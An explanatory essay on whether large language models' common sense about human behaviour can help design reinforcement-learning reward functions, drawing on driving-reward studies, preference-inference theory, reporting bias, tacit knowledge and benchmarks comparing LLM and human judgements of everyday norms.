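# LLM common sense about human behaviour as a basis for reward functions

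## Reward functions and what people leave unsaid

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings and chooses an action. A reward function, which is a rule that somebody set beforehand, turns that state and action into a number. Training changes the agent's behaviour to maximise the total of these numbers. The method has had its great successes where the aim is easy to write down. In chess or Go, for example, the rules determine who has won, and the reward can record the result.

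Driving a car or negotiating a salary comes with no such rule. People often know good behaviour in these tasks when they see it, but a designer has to turn that knowledge into a formula, and people leave much of it unsaid. Since 2023, several groups of researchers have used large language models (LLMs), programs trained on huge amounts of human writing, to supply the missing part. They reason that training on so much text by and about people gives a model common sense about how people behave, which a reward function can draw on.

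For example, a designer might want a car to drive itself through a town and write a reward with two terms. The car earns one point for every step at which its speed is between 9 and 10.5 metres per second (roughly 32 to 38 km/h), and another for every step at which it is within half a metre of its waypoints, the points that mark its route. The designer doesn't mention that passengers should be comfortable or that the car should not frighten cyclists. Now the car comes up behind a cyclist. If it slows down and moves out by a metre for ten steps, it loses twenty points. If it holds its speed and line and passes with about 10 cm to spare, it loses none. Training will favour the close pass because neither term penalises it.

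### The reward design problem

The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, π, which gives each possible action a probability in each state. One run of a policy from start to finish produces a sequence of states *s* and actions *a*, and the sum of the rewards along the way is the return:

G = r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + … + r(s_T, a_T)

The aim of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over many runs. Many algorithms alternate between estimating how well the current policy scores and changing it to score better. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* that even a perfect training algorithm is only as good as the measure it maximises. Better training would therefore make the car's close pass more reliable.

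The mathematics is silent on where r should come from. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned that gap into a problem of its own, and Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024), in *REvolve*, write it as a tuple of four parts, (M, R, π, F):

- M is the world model: the possible states, the possible actions, and how actions change states. For the car this means streets, traffic, steering and throttle.
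- R is the set of candidate reward functions. The designer's two-term formula is one member of it.
- π is the policy that comes out of training on a given candidate.
- F is the fitness function, the measure by which someone assesses the policy after training. It can be a formula or a human judgement.

To solve the problem is to find the candidate whose policy does best by the fitness function:

r* = argmax over r in R of E[F(θ)], where θ is a run of the policy trained on r

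For the car, F might be a group of residents who watch recordings of it in traffic. They would mark down the close pass, even though r gave it full points.

Keeping r and F apart is useful because rewarding an agent for fitness itself can be a poor choice, as Singh and colleagues showed. They put an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Eating relieved the agent's hunger for one step but was impossible while it was thirsty, and after a drink, thirst returned with probability 0.1 at each step. Fitness counted only the steps without hunger. Of the 3,240 reward functions they tried, many led to higher fitness than the best one based on hunger alone, and all of these also penalised thirst. Although thirst was not part of fitness, penalising it pushed the agent towards the water it needed in order to eat. The best reward function, then, need not resemble what people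 care about, so people have to judge a reward function by what an agent does after training, not just by whether they can find their wishes in it.

That requires a fitness function, which Hazra and colleagues see as a chicken-and-egg problem. A designer who could write a good measure of driving could arguably write a good reward just as easily. The researchers therefore use human judgment as the fitness function, because people can judge how good driving is even when they can't specify what makes it good.

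### Implicit and tacit knowledge

The car's designer knew that cyclists matter but left them out of the formula. This can happen for two different reasons.

People often leave things out of their instructions because they don't think to say them. A passenger who gives a taxi driver an address does not add that he should brake gently, though she could if he asked. Knowledge that people use to judge behaviour but leave out of their instructions is implicit. Some of it is also tacit, meaning that people cannot readily put it into words even when asked. The term goes back to the chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi, who started in *The Tacit Dimension* from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, we can pick out a face we know among a million others but usually cannot say how. In a 1962 article, Polanyi offered a reason. We know some things only by relying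 on them while we attend to something else, as we rely on the features while attending to the face. If we turn our attention to one feature by itself, we lose its bearing on the whole.

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins later divided Polanyi's notion of tacit knowledge into three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if someone made the effort. Somatic tacit knowledge is what people can do with their bodies but cannot explain, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge is what people have as members of a society. In the terms used here, relational knowledge is implicit but not tacit, which matters to a designer because effort alone can recover it.

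Designers can largely account for passenger comfort once reminded of it, by adding a penalty for harsh movements. The expert-written driving reward that Hazra and colleagues used for comparison penalises the spread of the last four steering actions, and also penalises coming within six metres of an object ahead. Both terms are sensible, but they cover only part of what a passenger or a cyclist would complain about. The steering term doesn't penalise hard braking, and the distance sensor points forward, so it misses a cyclist beside the rear door. An experienced driver can quickly decide how much room to give a wobbling cyclist on a wet road with a van close behind, but might struggle to state the rule.

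Knox and colleagues list missing attributes among the common faults of reward functions. In their example, a car rewarded only for progress may learn to accelerate and jerk in ways that passengers dislike, because the reward function omits passenger experience. They also name bicyclists, pedestrians and nearby residents among those whose interests a driving reward should reflect, and they add that values and driving culture differ from region to region. A list of attributes that is complete for one town could therefore be wrong for another.

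### How experts write rewards

Specialists make these mistakes too. Knox and colleagues examined 19 publications on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving, ten of them in detail, and found flaws nearly everywhere. At least 13 of the 19 used reward shaping, which means rewarding the agent for behaviour that the designer expects to lead to success, as well as for success itself. Singh's penalty for thirst is a harmless example. The waypoint term in the car's reward is also shaping, since staying near waypoints is not the purpose of a trip. Shaping causes problems when the behaviour it encourages conflicts with the designer's aim. One of the published rewards penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving over to give an erratic pedestrian more space. Some ways of shaping a reward provably leave the best policies unchanged, but none of the eight shaped rewards that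 Knox and colleagues studied closely came with that guarantee.

They then ran a test that requires no training. It compares a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Presumably everyone would prefer the parked car. Nine of the ten closely studied papers gave enough detail to compute both returns, and the crash scored higher in seven of those nine. For example, if a reward function gives 100 points for a whole trip, in proportion to the distance covered, and subtracts 10 for a collision, the car that crashes halfway gets 40 points and the parked car gets none.

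A larger penalty corrects the ordering but may still reward too much risk. With 100 points off for a collision, the crash earns −50. If p is the share of trips that succeed, driving is worth the same as staying parked when 100p − 50(1 − p) = 0, or when p is one third. The reward would therefore rate a car that crashes on almost two trips out of three above one that stays parked. Knox and colleagues worked out the same break-even point for the nine published rewards. Even under the strictest, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as a rough estimate for a legally drunk American of 16 or 17 and still score as well as a parked one. They acknowledge that road safety is hardly a fair standard for one of the nine, which came from a racing video game. One argument for a lenient penalty is that a heavy one early in training can teach the agent never to move. Knox and colleagues answer that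 a designer can start from a better policy, or raise the penalty by stages to its true value, without writing a reckless reward into the definition of the task.

All eight teams that described to Knox and colleagues how they designed their driving rewards had written a reward, trained an agent, looked at the result, adjusted the reward and tried again. The practice extends beyond driving. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues reported that 92 per cent of 24 practitioners had designed their latest reward this way. They also watched 30 people do the same for a version of Singh's hungry and thirsty agent. The participants were mostly doctoral students, with some master's students and advanced undergraduates, and all had experience or training in reinforcement learning. Each had an hour to choose a training algorithm, its settings and a reward function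 made up of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

When food and water lay in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 participants chose rewards that made the intended policy the best one. Only 14 did so when food and water were in opposite corners, so 53 per cent wrote a reward that failed to encode the task. One participant reasoned that it is best to be neither hungry nor thirsty (1.0), worst to be both (−1.0), and better to be only hungry (0.3) than only thirsty (−0.35). Under that reward, the best policy is to stand at the water and drink for ever, because each step there earns 0.3, while a trip to the food risks making the agent thirsty as well as hungry, at −1.0 a step. Most participants (83 per cent) rated how good each state is by itself in this way, whereas the algorithm maximises a sum over time. Only 30 per cent mentioned how rewards accumulate.

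Trial and error did not reliably help people choose better reward functions. Booth and colleagues re-tested the rewards of 22 participants who had each tried several and settled on one that worked at least in the easy layouts. Fifteen of them had discarded a reward that did clearly better with at least one of three standard training algorithms. In a separate experiment, the researchers ranked 5,196 reward functions by the performance they led to, then changed the discount factor, a setting for how much later rewards count against immediate ones. The new ranking was almost unrelated to the old one, which suggests that a reward may look good because of the training set-up in which it was tested.

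This is one toy task, and an hour is not long. But Booth and colleagues told their participants exactly what counted as success, so nothing was implicit, and about half still got the reward wrong. The task therefore separates knowing what people want from expressing it as a reward, which the driving papers cannot do. An LLM that is to replace the designer needs both skills.

### The claim about language models

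Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) argue in *Reward Design with Language Models* that LLMs are useful for this because the scale of their training data allows them to "capture meaningful commonsense priors about human behavior". These priors are what the model already assumes about people before it is told about the user or the task. Their example is a negotiator who should be "versatile". Versatility is hard to write as a formula, but users can describe it or give an example or two, and the model's prior is supposed to supply the details they leave out. The LLM reads an account of what the agent did and answers whether it fits the description. That answer serves as a proxy reward, which stands in for what people want but agrees with it only in some situations.

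Hazra and colleagues make a more guarded claim, hypothesising that LLMs "guided by human feedback" can formulate reward functions that reflect human implicit knowledge. Here the model writes the reward as program code, and people compare videos of the resulting behaviour and comment on them. Because of this feedback, a success would not necessarily show that the model already had the implicit knowledge. If viewers object to the way the car passes cyclists and the next version of the code has a term for it, the knowledge came from the viewers and the model translated it into code. Hazra and colleagues also use "implicit" and "tacit" more or less interchangeably, so their hypothesis could hold for what people omit but not for what they cannot put into words.

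Both groups used models that are now old, GPT-3 and GPT-4 Turbo, but the claim does not depend on a particular model. However, it conflates three questions that can have different answers.

To test whether an LLM has common sense about human behaviour, someone can ask it whether a cyclist would mind a car passing within a few inches at speed, and compare its answer with what cyclists say. Cases are harder when people disagree or when the right answer depends on the town.

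An LLM's knowledge of human behaviour may not make it into the reward it writes. A model might answer every question about cyclists correctly and then write a reward based only on speed and waypoints. Code can refer only to quantities that the simulator or sensors supply, so if none of them records the gap between the car and a bicycle beside it, the reward can't take that gap into account. The model might also make the same mistake as Booth's participants and score each moment sensibly while the total favours absurd behaviour.

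A reward that matches people's judgments may stop matching them once an agent is trained on it. Suppose the model does add a penalty for every step that the car spends close to a cyclist. On ordinary driving, the new reward and the residents might rank every recording alike. But training favours whatever raises the total reward, and one way to spend fewer steps close to a cyclist is to accelerate past. The reward would then rise even though the residents would consider the driving worse than before.

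## Whether text contains what people do not say

A designer who cannot write down what people want could try to infer it from what they do, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. For the car that comes up behind a cyclist, she could record thousands of human drivers in the same position and search for a reward function that explains their driving. This seems to avoid the problem of unstated knowledge, because drivers give cyclists room whether or not they can state the rule, and it would make language models unnecessary. However, behaviour by itself fits every possible reward function, and one argument for using LLMs starts from that result.

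### Why watching people is not enough

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) divides a person into two parts. Her reward function R is what she wants. Her planner p, which includes all her skill, biases and mistakes, turns R into a policy π. An observer sees only π, and any pair (p, R) that satisfies p(R) = π explains it.

Suppose that a driver behind a cyclist can either wait or squeeze past, and that she always waits. At least three pairs explain this:

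| Driver | Planner | Reward for waiting | Reward for squeezing past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | takes the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 |
| Perverse | takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 |
| Indifferent | waits whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 |

The perverse driver would rather squeeze past but always picks the action she likes least, so she waits, and all three drivers behave identically. But an agent that took the wheel and maximised the driver's reward would wait if it replaced the competent driver and squeeze past if it replaced the perverse one.

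More recordings would not help identify a person's reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. They show that the person could still have any reward function R, because for each R there is a planner that ignores it and outputs the observed policy. Whatever an agent does on her behalf, she might have a reward function under which the result falls short of the best outcome by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

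Scientists usually deal with an excess of explanations by preferring the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity K, the length of the shortest program that describes it. Turning (p, R) into its negative (−p, −R) takes only a short extra instruction, so the two lengths differ by at most a small constant c:

|K(p, R) − K(−p, −R)| ≤ c

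Simplicity therefore can't distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite. It also favours explanations that nobody would accept. One is a reward function that gives the driver a point for whatever she does in each situation. If she squeezes past a cyclist while glancing at her phone, it counts the lapse as something she wanted. A program can generate this function from the policy with a few added instructions, so it's never much longer than the simplest pair that fits.

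The result depends on the programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the right pair is a single character, but only if they already knew the right pair. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair people would consider reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how strong each human bias is and in which situations. The problem of the negated reward doesn't depend on this conjecture.

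Opposite goals can lie behind ordinary behaviour, not only behind far-fetched cases such as a driver who always does what she likes least. In Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example, Alice has a full house and loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls instead of folding. She may want his money and have worked out that he is unlikely to hold both tens. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he will. In this hand, the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other, and Alice acts sensibly under both.

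Armstrong and Mindermann argue that even someone who watches Alice for the rest of the evening needs assumptions about what people want and how they go wrong to interpret her other hands. People often agree when they judge one another's goals, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone, which Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*. Existing methods of inverse reinforcement learning also make such assumptions, usually that people act optimally apart from random errors, which describes systematic bias poorly.

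### Armstrong's case for language models

The computer scientist Stuart Russell questioned whether any of this matters in practice. He argued that it would be ridiculous to suppose that Garry Kasparov was trying to lose when he won a game against the chess computer Deep Blue in 1997. Armstrong answered in *Large language models can provide “normative assumptions” for learning human preferences*, a blog post online by February 2023. He agreed about Kasparov but pointed out that he had tried to lose to his young daughter at chess and had sometimes failed. We interpret the two games differently because we know how people feel about prize money and their daughters.

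Armstrong proposed that LLMs can supply this knowledge. Human writing is full of descriptions of what people did and why, so a model trained on it has absorbed people's normative assumptions. He tested this on GPT-3 with two prompts. In one, Kasparov plays Deep Blue for $700,000 and moves his queen to d3, although d4 would have been better. In the other, he makes the same mistake against his young daughter, whom he is trying to encourage to play. Armstrong asked both times whether Kasparov really wanted to win. GPT-3's answer for the game against Deep Blue was that he definitely did. Its answer for the game with his daughter was that one could not be certain, but that he probably cared more about her enjoyment.

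These are sensible answers, and the same chess move led to different conclusions about the player's goal. But the test is easy, because the daughter prompt includes the statement that Kasparov was trying to encourage her, which is most of the answer. A harder test would describe only the players and the moves.

It's also unclear how much of the success came from text. One commenter got the same answers from text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on human feedback, but a wide range of unhelpful ones from the original davinci model. The feedback may have taught the model something about people, or merely taught it to answer questions using knowledge it already had.

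Armstrong attached two caveats. The first is that the model works only with descriptions, so its words have to be grounded, meaning they must refer to the same things as ours do. A model could write well about "human flourishing" while the system that uses it applies the phrase to something else. The second is that people have no definition of "human" or "flourishing" that covers every future situation, so the system would have to extend these concepts to new cases roughly as we would.

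Another commenter raised the more basic objection that sentences of the form "she did X, therefore she must want Y" are rare, and that those that exist are often inaccurate or incomplete because goals are hard to put into words. Since behaviour is easier to describe, the commenter suggested using the model to predict what a person with a given goal would do, then looking for the goals for which the predictions match what she did. For Alice, one would ask how a player who wants money would act, and how a player who wants Bob would act. This makes better use of what people write, but several goals may still fit, as in the poker hand.

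### What people write down

A third reader of Armstrong's post doubted that grounding would be a problem, arguing that "dogs are mammals" is a more common sentence than "dogs are reptiles" because dogs are mammals, so the statistics of text reflect the world. That holds for dogs, but ten years earlier *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) had shown how badly it can fail for ordinary life. The paper used Google's counts of phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. In that text, "murdered" occurred 2,843,529 times and "breathed" 725,034 times, and people "were late" about 15 times as often as they were "on time". American motorcycles crashed 101,474 times in 2006 and American aeroplanes 83 times, yet plane crashes were mentioned on the web more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes.

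Gordon and Van Durme call this discrepancy between the world and its description *reporting bias*. They attribute it partly to the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers should say as much as their listeners need and no more. Writers don't mention that a man has two legs, because readers assume it. People also prefer interesting topics, and what interests them varies with the kind of writing. A program that learns from text can therefore make odd mistakes. Cyc, a system from a long-running project to give computers common sense, once inferred that everyone born before 1900 had been famous, because its database included only famous people from that time.

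Gordon and Van Durme think people never state some knowledge because they are born with it or learn it before they can speak. One of their examples is that people do and say things for reasons, such as to get food or pleasure or to avoid suffering. An observer needs an assumption very close to this one to infer goals from behaviour, so some of the most important normative assumptions are among the least likely to appear in writing.

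Unstated knowledge can still leave traces in text. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that people have two legs. "Sally crashed her car into a tree but wasn't hurt" implies that crashes usually hurt people, since the writer would otherwise have no reason to say "but". A cyclist who complains that a van passed close enough to touch shows that she expects more room, even if she doesn't say how much. The hope is that LLMs can pick up such hints across billions of sentences.

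*Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* (Shwartz and Choi, 2020) used American statistics to estimate how often people blink, eat, marry or are murdered in a lifetime, and compared the figures with the scores that models gave to each verb in sentences such as "The person is ___". On a measure of divergence where zero is a perfect match, raw phrase counts from the web scored 2.94, RoBERTa 3.08, and BERT and GPT-2 both 3.77, so all three models matched real frequencies less closely than the raw counts did. The models did better on some common actions, including blinking and eating, but exaggerated rare ones. BERT's top completion of "The person is ___" was "killed", ahead of "married". The comparison is rough because such scores are not meant as frequencies, though researchers often used them to judge how plausible an event is.

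Shwartz and Choi also tried to use the hints in sentences with "but". They asked models to choose the more likely outcome of an event and added statements such as "yet, surprisingly, she did not lose her appetite", but accuracy usually fell. The models associated onions with watering eyes but mostly ignored the word "not", so they treated as plausible a sentence about a cook who had run out of onions and whose eyes did not water.

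Those models are tiny by current standards. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, asked larger ones, including GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, for the typical colours of objects. They concluded that very large models can overcome some reporting bias from text alone, at least where the bias comes from words that often appear next to each other. That is encouraging, but the colour of a banana is much simpler than what cyclists expect of drivers, so a model could get every colour right and still misjudge how people behave.

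Reporting bias may even help reward design in one respect. Gordon and Van Durme suggest that people are more likely to mention things they value, even unsurprising ones. Cyclists write about the drivers who frightened them, not the hundreds who passed without incident. A model trained on their complaints could learn well what they dislike. It would learn less about how much room a normal driver leaves, or how often a close pass ends in a collision. A designer needs that information too, to decide how heavily to penalise a close pass compared with a delay.

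### Which tacit knowledge text could carry

Some knowledge may be missing from text because it is impossible to write down, rather than because people happen not to write it down. Collins's division of tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective kinds is useful here.

Relational tacit knowledge, which people leave unsaid but could describe with some effort, is the most promising kind for LLMs because other people may have written about it at length. The taxi passenger doesn't tell her driver to brake gently, but an instructor might explain this in a manual, or an angry customer in a review. An LLM could make all of this available to a designer.

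People can't learn somatic tacit knowledge, such as how to balance on a bicycle, by reading. But a reward function only has to score the riding, and a sensor that measures wobble might be enough for that. Scoring is harder when it depends on how something feels. Passengers feel when braking becomes unpleasant, but a designer can't work out that limit in metres per second squared from the word "gently". Text would help only if someone had measured the limit and published it.

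Collective tacit knowledge, which people have as members of a community, is the disputed case. Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, argue that scientists know which papers to ignore because they have spent years talking with other experts face to face. LLMs have no such experience and work from the statistics of what people have put on the internet. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) summarises a related argument by Collins and Thorne that much of the recent progress of LLMs reflects people writing down more of what they used to say aloud, so the intelligence remains with the people. That would hardly be a drawback for a designer, who needs the knowledge to be available but need not care whose intelligence produced it.

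The argument is also strongest for small, closed groups, but road users are a large, open group and complain in public all the time. However, Collins and colleagues point out that the scientific mainstream dominates online text about science, whereas everyday discourse contains nearly as much disreputable material as respectable. Text about driving includes the views of people who think cyclists should get off the road. A model has to learn which views its users would endorse, and it can't learn that from how often each view appears.

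Budding (2025) argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that an LLM can itself have tacit knowledge, in the sense defined by the philosopher Martin Davies. For Davies, a system knows a rule explicitly if it stores the rule as a statement, as a database does. A system merely conforms to a rule if its outputs match what the rule would give. Tacit knowledge lies between the two. It requires an internal structure that corresponds to the rule and causes the behaviour, even though nobody can simply read the rule off that structure.

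Budding's example is a program that sorts pictures of cats and dogs. It might distinguish them by whether the ears are pointed or floppy, or by whether the pupils are slitted or round, and on ordinary pictures the two rules give the same answers. Researchers can tell the rules apart with a picture of a dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils, but they have to look inside the program to learn what causes its answers. For LLMs, she cites an experiment in which researchers changed the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Berlin in a model's internal record. When asked about a walk to the tower, the model then mentioned passing the Brandenburg Gate. A structure inside the model had evidently caused a set of related answers. Davies denied that neural networks could meet his conditions. Budding replies that modern LLMs can, and considers the evidence convincing but preliminary.

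This is a different sense of "tacit" from that of Polanyi and Collins. Anyone can say where the Eiffel Tower is, so the experiment doesn't show that a model contains anything people can't put into words. The experiment is more relevant to Armstrong's worry about new cases. If an LLM approves of slow overtaking because of an internal rule about frightening people, it should also object to a car that creeps up silently behind a pedestrian. If it merely conforms to such a rule on familiar examples, we have no reason to expect it to object.

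### What ratings and images add

One reply to all these doubts is that developers no longer train LLMs on text alone. They also use human ratings and images, which might contain what writers leave out.

The best evidence on ratings comes from *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 317 million real human judgements, such as votes, prizes and acceptances, on 2.8 million texts, from jokes and short stories to patents and mathematical proofs. They compared two ways of predicting which texts people had preferred. One used written criteria, which an LLM and simple programs applied to each text. The other trained a model directly on the texts and judgements, so it could pick up patterns nobody had stated.

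The directly trained model predicted better than the criteria in all seven fields. In creative writing and peer review, the criteria missed 34 to 39 per cent of the preference that the model could predict. For votes on Reddit stories, Spangher and colleagues increased the number of criteria from 8 to 144. This raised accuracy from 0.607 to 0.665, where 0.5 is guessing, and they estimated that adding more criteria would never raise it above 0.668. The directly trained model stayed at about 0.73 even after they corrected for misleading cues. Better prompts and stronger LLM judges did not close the gap either.

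People's choices contain information that written criteria lack, even when a model with plenty of background knowledge applies those criteria. The gap tended to be larger where more people took part in each judgement, with a correlation of 0.46 across 28 tasks. Spangher and colleagues regard this as consistent with Collins's collective tacit knowledge but don't claim that the gap is tacit knowledge. Either way, the model that closed the gap had learned from a large record of judgements in the same field, which supports collecting ratings more than relying on what an LLM already assumes.

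LLMs may also help put such patterns into words. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) describes a method in which a model analyses records of experts' decisions and writes out steps that novices can follow. When an expert can't explain a decision, someone else may be able to. If the method carries over to driving, a designer could use recordings of good drivers to learn things the drivers would never have told her.

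Images help models most with what people see but rarely mention. Weir, Poliak and Van Durme, in *Probing Neural Language Models for Human Tacit Assumptions*, tested whether models trained on text share people's unstated beliefs about everyday things. Shwartz and Choi report that the models did better on facts such as "a bear is an animal" than on how things look or feel. This gap seems to come from what the text leaves out. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) reports that blind people's beliefs about the colours of animals show a similar gap, consistent with how little sighted people say about those colours, and that models trained on images as well as text do better on visual concepts. Captions help less because people who label pictures also leave out the obvious, as *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) notes.

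A model could learn how much room drivers usually leave from video of a busy street, which would show thousands of uneventful overtakings that nobody would write about. But this is still behaviour, so by Armstrong and Mindermann's result the footage can't establish whether drivers leave a metre because they care about cyclists, fear a fine, or misjudge the width of their cars. Ratings are more direct evidence of what people want, since a resident can say that a pass was too close. But a rating is also behaviour, and to treat it as her preference, a designer has to assume that she noticed what mattered and marked down what she disliked.

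## How well models know shared judgements and norms

Researchers have compared LLMs' answers with people's on thousands of everyday statements and situations, and the results seem to conflict. In one large test, most models showed less common sense than a typical person, while in another, every model did better than nearly every person.

### Agreeing with the majority

Tests of common sense usually have an answer key, which assumes that everyone finds the same things obvious. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) used people's own answers instead. It covered 4,407 short English statements from sources such as news stories, campaign emails, books of aphorisms and databases of everyday facts. The human participants were 2,046 US residents on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks. Each person saw 50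 statements and said whether they agreed with each one and whether they thought most other people would. On average, 23 people rated each statement.

The researchers put the same two questions to 35 LLMs. A model's consensus score is the share of statements on which its own opinion matches that of the human majority. Its awareness score is the share on which it correctly predicts the majority's opinion, whatever its own. The overall score, which Nguyen and colleagues call commonsensicality, is the geometric mean of the two:

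commonsensicality = √(consensus × awareness)

A model that always correctly predicted the majority's judgement but agreed with it only half the time would score √(0.5 × 1), or about 71 per cent.

Twelve of the 21 people who rated the statement "Eighty percent of success is showing up" agreed with it. Claude 3 Opus disagreed but predicted that most people would agree, so the statement raised its awareness score and lowered its consensus score. If two of the 12 had changed their minds, the majority would have disagreed and the effect on both scores would have reversed. A split this close counts the same as a unanimous vote in the scoring.

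Twenty-five of the 35 models scored below the human median. The best, Mistral's Mixtral-8x22B, scored 82.3 per cent and beat 64.5 per cent of the participants, while Claude 3 Opus beat only about a third. Larger models tended to score higher than smaller ones from the same family, but Flan-T5-XXL, a fairly small Google model from 2022, scored about as well as GPT-4. A model's score also did not track its popularity with users who compare chatbots side by side.

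Most of these models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3, Gemini Pro 1.0, Llama 2 and 3, Falcon and Qwen2, were released by mid-2024. The main exception is GPT-5, released in August 2025, which Nguyen and colleagues name among the large models that some much smaller ones matched or beat. Current models might reach the human median more easily, but there's little sign that newer models did better simply because they were newer.

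Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether a model can tell which statements people agree on. For this they treated the model as a whole population. If it answers "yes" with a probability of 95 per cent, they count 95 per cent of its imaginary people as agreeing. Each statement then gets its own score, in which consensus measures how far opinion is from an even split:

consensus = 2 × |share who agree − 0.5|

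Nineteen of 22 people agreed with the statement "Experience is imperative to run a country", which gives a consensus of 0.73. Twenty-one expected most others to agree, so awareness was 0.95 and the statement scored √(0.73 × 0.95), or 0.83. Among GPT-3.5's imaginary people, 95 per cent agreed but only 40 per cent expected most others to, so the score was √(0.90 × 0.40), or 0.60.

Across all the statements, the best models' scores correlated with the human scores at 0.43, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. When the researchers split the participants into two random halves, the scores from the two halves correlated at 0.60. A perfect model could score higher than 0.60, because models are compared with the full sample, whose scores are less noisy than those of either half. GPT-4o's correlation was only 0.13, lower than the older GPT-3.5's 0.33. Nguyen and colleagues suspect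 that training on human feedback partly explains this, because it pushes models towards a single confident answer and so hides how divided people are.

Almost all the models also looked more sensible on statements of fact or statements about the physical world than on statements about social life. This matters for reward design because factual knowledge, such as knowing that plants need light, is little help in judging how to treat other people, such as cyclists.

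### Predicting the average rating

A test of manners found the opposite. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) combined 37 behaviours with 15 places to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. In the United States, 555 people had each rated how appropriate 50 of the scenarios were, from 0 to 9. The models had to estimate the average rating that Americans would give.

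GPT-4.5's estimates were off from the participants' average answer by 0.68 points on average, a smaller error than that of any of the 555 participants. GPT-4.5 could answer in decimals while participants had to choose whole numbers, but it still beat 553 of them with its estimates rounded. In a second round, also with rounded answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat 98.7 per cent of participants, GPT-5 97.8 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4 96.0 per cent.

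The largest errors show the limits of this knowledge. People rated reading in church 6.43 on average, but GPT-4.5 estimated 2.73 and Claude Sonnet 4 estimated even lower. Strimling and colleagues suggest that people were rating the reading of hymns and scripture, while the models were rating someone who ignores the service to read a book. All four models rated mumbling at the cinema too harshly. Mumbling is rude in most places but is the considerate way to talk during a film. They also rated kissing there too leniently, perhaps because films and novels often include it but rarely show how it affects the people sitting behind.

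The models tended to make the same mistakes, with correlations of 0.29 to 0.60 between their errors. If a designer checks one model's reward against another model's judgement, the two could therefore agree even when both are wrong.

### How both results can be true

The people in Strimling's study gave their own ratings, whereas the models predicted the average rating. Suppose ten people rate singing on a bus, and five give it a 3 and five give it a 7. The average is 5, so each person is two points off. A model that predicts 5 would have no error and would outperform all ten people, even though none of them rated the singing a 5.

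Strimling and colleagues acknowledge the difference but think the comparison is still fair. They argue that someone rating how appropriate it is to sing on a bus is mostly reporting what she takes the shared norm to be, not her personal taste. That is plausible, since people can find something acceptable without liking it. But every honest disagreement about the norm still counts as a human error in this comparison. Strimling and colleagues themselves propose a better test, in which people would also predict the average.

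Nguyen's second question comes close to this, because it asks both people and models what most others think. The models' awareness scores were roughly equal to their consensus scores, largely because they gave the same answer to both questions about 90 per cent of the time. Asking these models for a prediction was evidently not enough to make them outstanding. The choice of statements probably explains much of the remaining difference between the two studies. Almost a third of Nguyen's statements were aphorisms or came from political emails, and people may reject a slogan for many reasons, whereas they disagree much less about whether one may shout in church. Strimling's models were also newer, and their scores gave credit for near misses, which isn't possible with yes-or-no answers.

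If a reward should reflect what residents think of a car's driving, the LLM needs to predict their view well but doesn't need to share it. A designer who asks "Was this good driving?" is asking for the LLM's own opinion. It would be safer to name the town and ask how its residents would rate the driving on average.

### Norms in other countries

Models' judgements of norms may not change much from one society to another. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) repeated the American test with 150 scenarios in 90 societies. It compared four models with a survey of 25,422 people described in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025).

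Within a single society, the models could tell acceptable behaviour from unacceptable behaviour quite well, with average correlations of 0.83 to 0.87. But much of that comes from knowing things that hold nearly everywhere, for example that laughter suits a party better than a funeral. To isolate what the models knew about each society, Eriksson and colleagues took one scenario at a time and compared the estimates across countries:

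| Model | Estimated differences between societies, as a share of surveyed differences | Correlation with the surveyed pattern | Respondents outperformed, average over societies | Range across societies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | 0.27 | 55% | 5–94% |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 0.24 | 46% | 2–92% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 0.23 | 82% | 17–99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 0.33 | 58% | 4–99% |

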